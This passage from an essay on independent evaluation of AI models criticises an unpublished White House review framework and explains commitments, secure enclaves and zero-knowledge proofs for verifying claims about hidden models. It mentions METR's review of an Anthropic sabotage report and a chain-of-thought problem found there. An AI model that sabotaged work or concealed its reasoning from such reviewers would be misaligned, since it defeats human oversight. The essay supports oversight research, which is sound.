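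A second reviewer would help, especially one that didn't also depend on the developer's goodwill. A short list of what the first reviewer asked for and didn't get would help too. The list would rarely be useful to competitors, who could already guess that a developer has training records and staff who understand them.

### The White House's unpublished framework

The American government has asked for the same kind of trust. In August 2026, officials briefed a few technology companies on a new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models and said they would not publish it, according to Semafor. Companies outside the meeting may therefore not know enough about the reviews to volunteer for them. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump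 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents anyway.

The White House did not tell Semafor why it was keeping the framework private. It would have good reason to hide the test questions, but that doesn't justify hiding which risks the reviewers look for, how they decide, or what a company must do if its model does badly. Publishing these details need not reveal a developer's trade secrets. Keeping them secret may favour the companies that attended the briefing, because they can prepare for a review their competitors haven't read about.

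### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Some techniques from computer science reduce how much anyone has to trust a reviewer. The simplest is a cryptographic commitment. The developer runs the model file through a function that produces a short code, and publishes the code. The code doesn't reveal the model, but changing even one parameter would change the code. A regulator that later obtains the file can check that it is the one the developer tested.

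A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that keeps data encrypted while a program works on it, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer loads its model, the evaluator loads its questions, and the chip certifies which program it ran. Only the score comes out, so the parameters stay hidden from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating proprietary AI systems, argues that people often overlook the need to keep the evaluator's questions private, and that results can be hard to trust without that privacy. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, for instance, every prompt went to OpenAI's servers.

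A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. A developer could prove that a hidden model produced a particular answer, and a commitment would tie the proof to a particular version of the model. These proofs are slow to produce for large models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving 1,000 runs one after another would take about ten days, and frontier models are probably far larger.

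Enclaves are closer to practical use, because Nvidia has sold AI chips with this kind of protection since the H100. But the three METR cases relied on confidentiality agreements and personal assurances. An enclave can check a claim that both sides have defined in advance, such as a score on a fixed test, provided the developer loads the right model. It couldn't have replaced METR's review of the sabotage report, because METR discovered the problem with the chain of thought by asking Anthropic to explain an answer.
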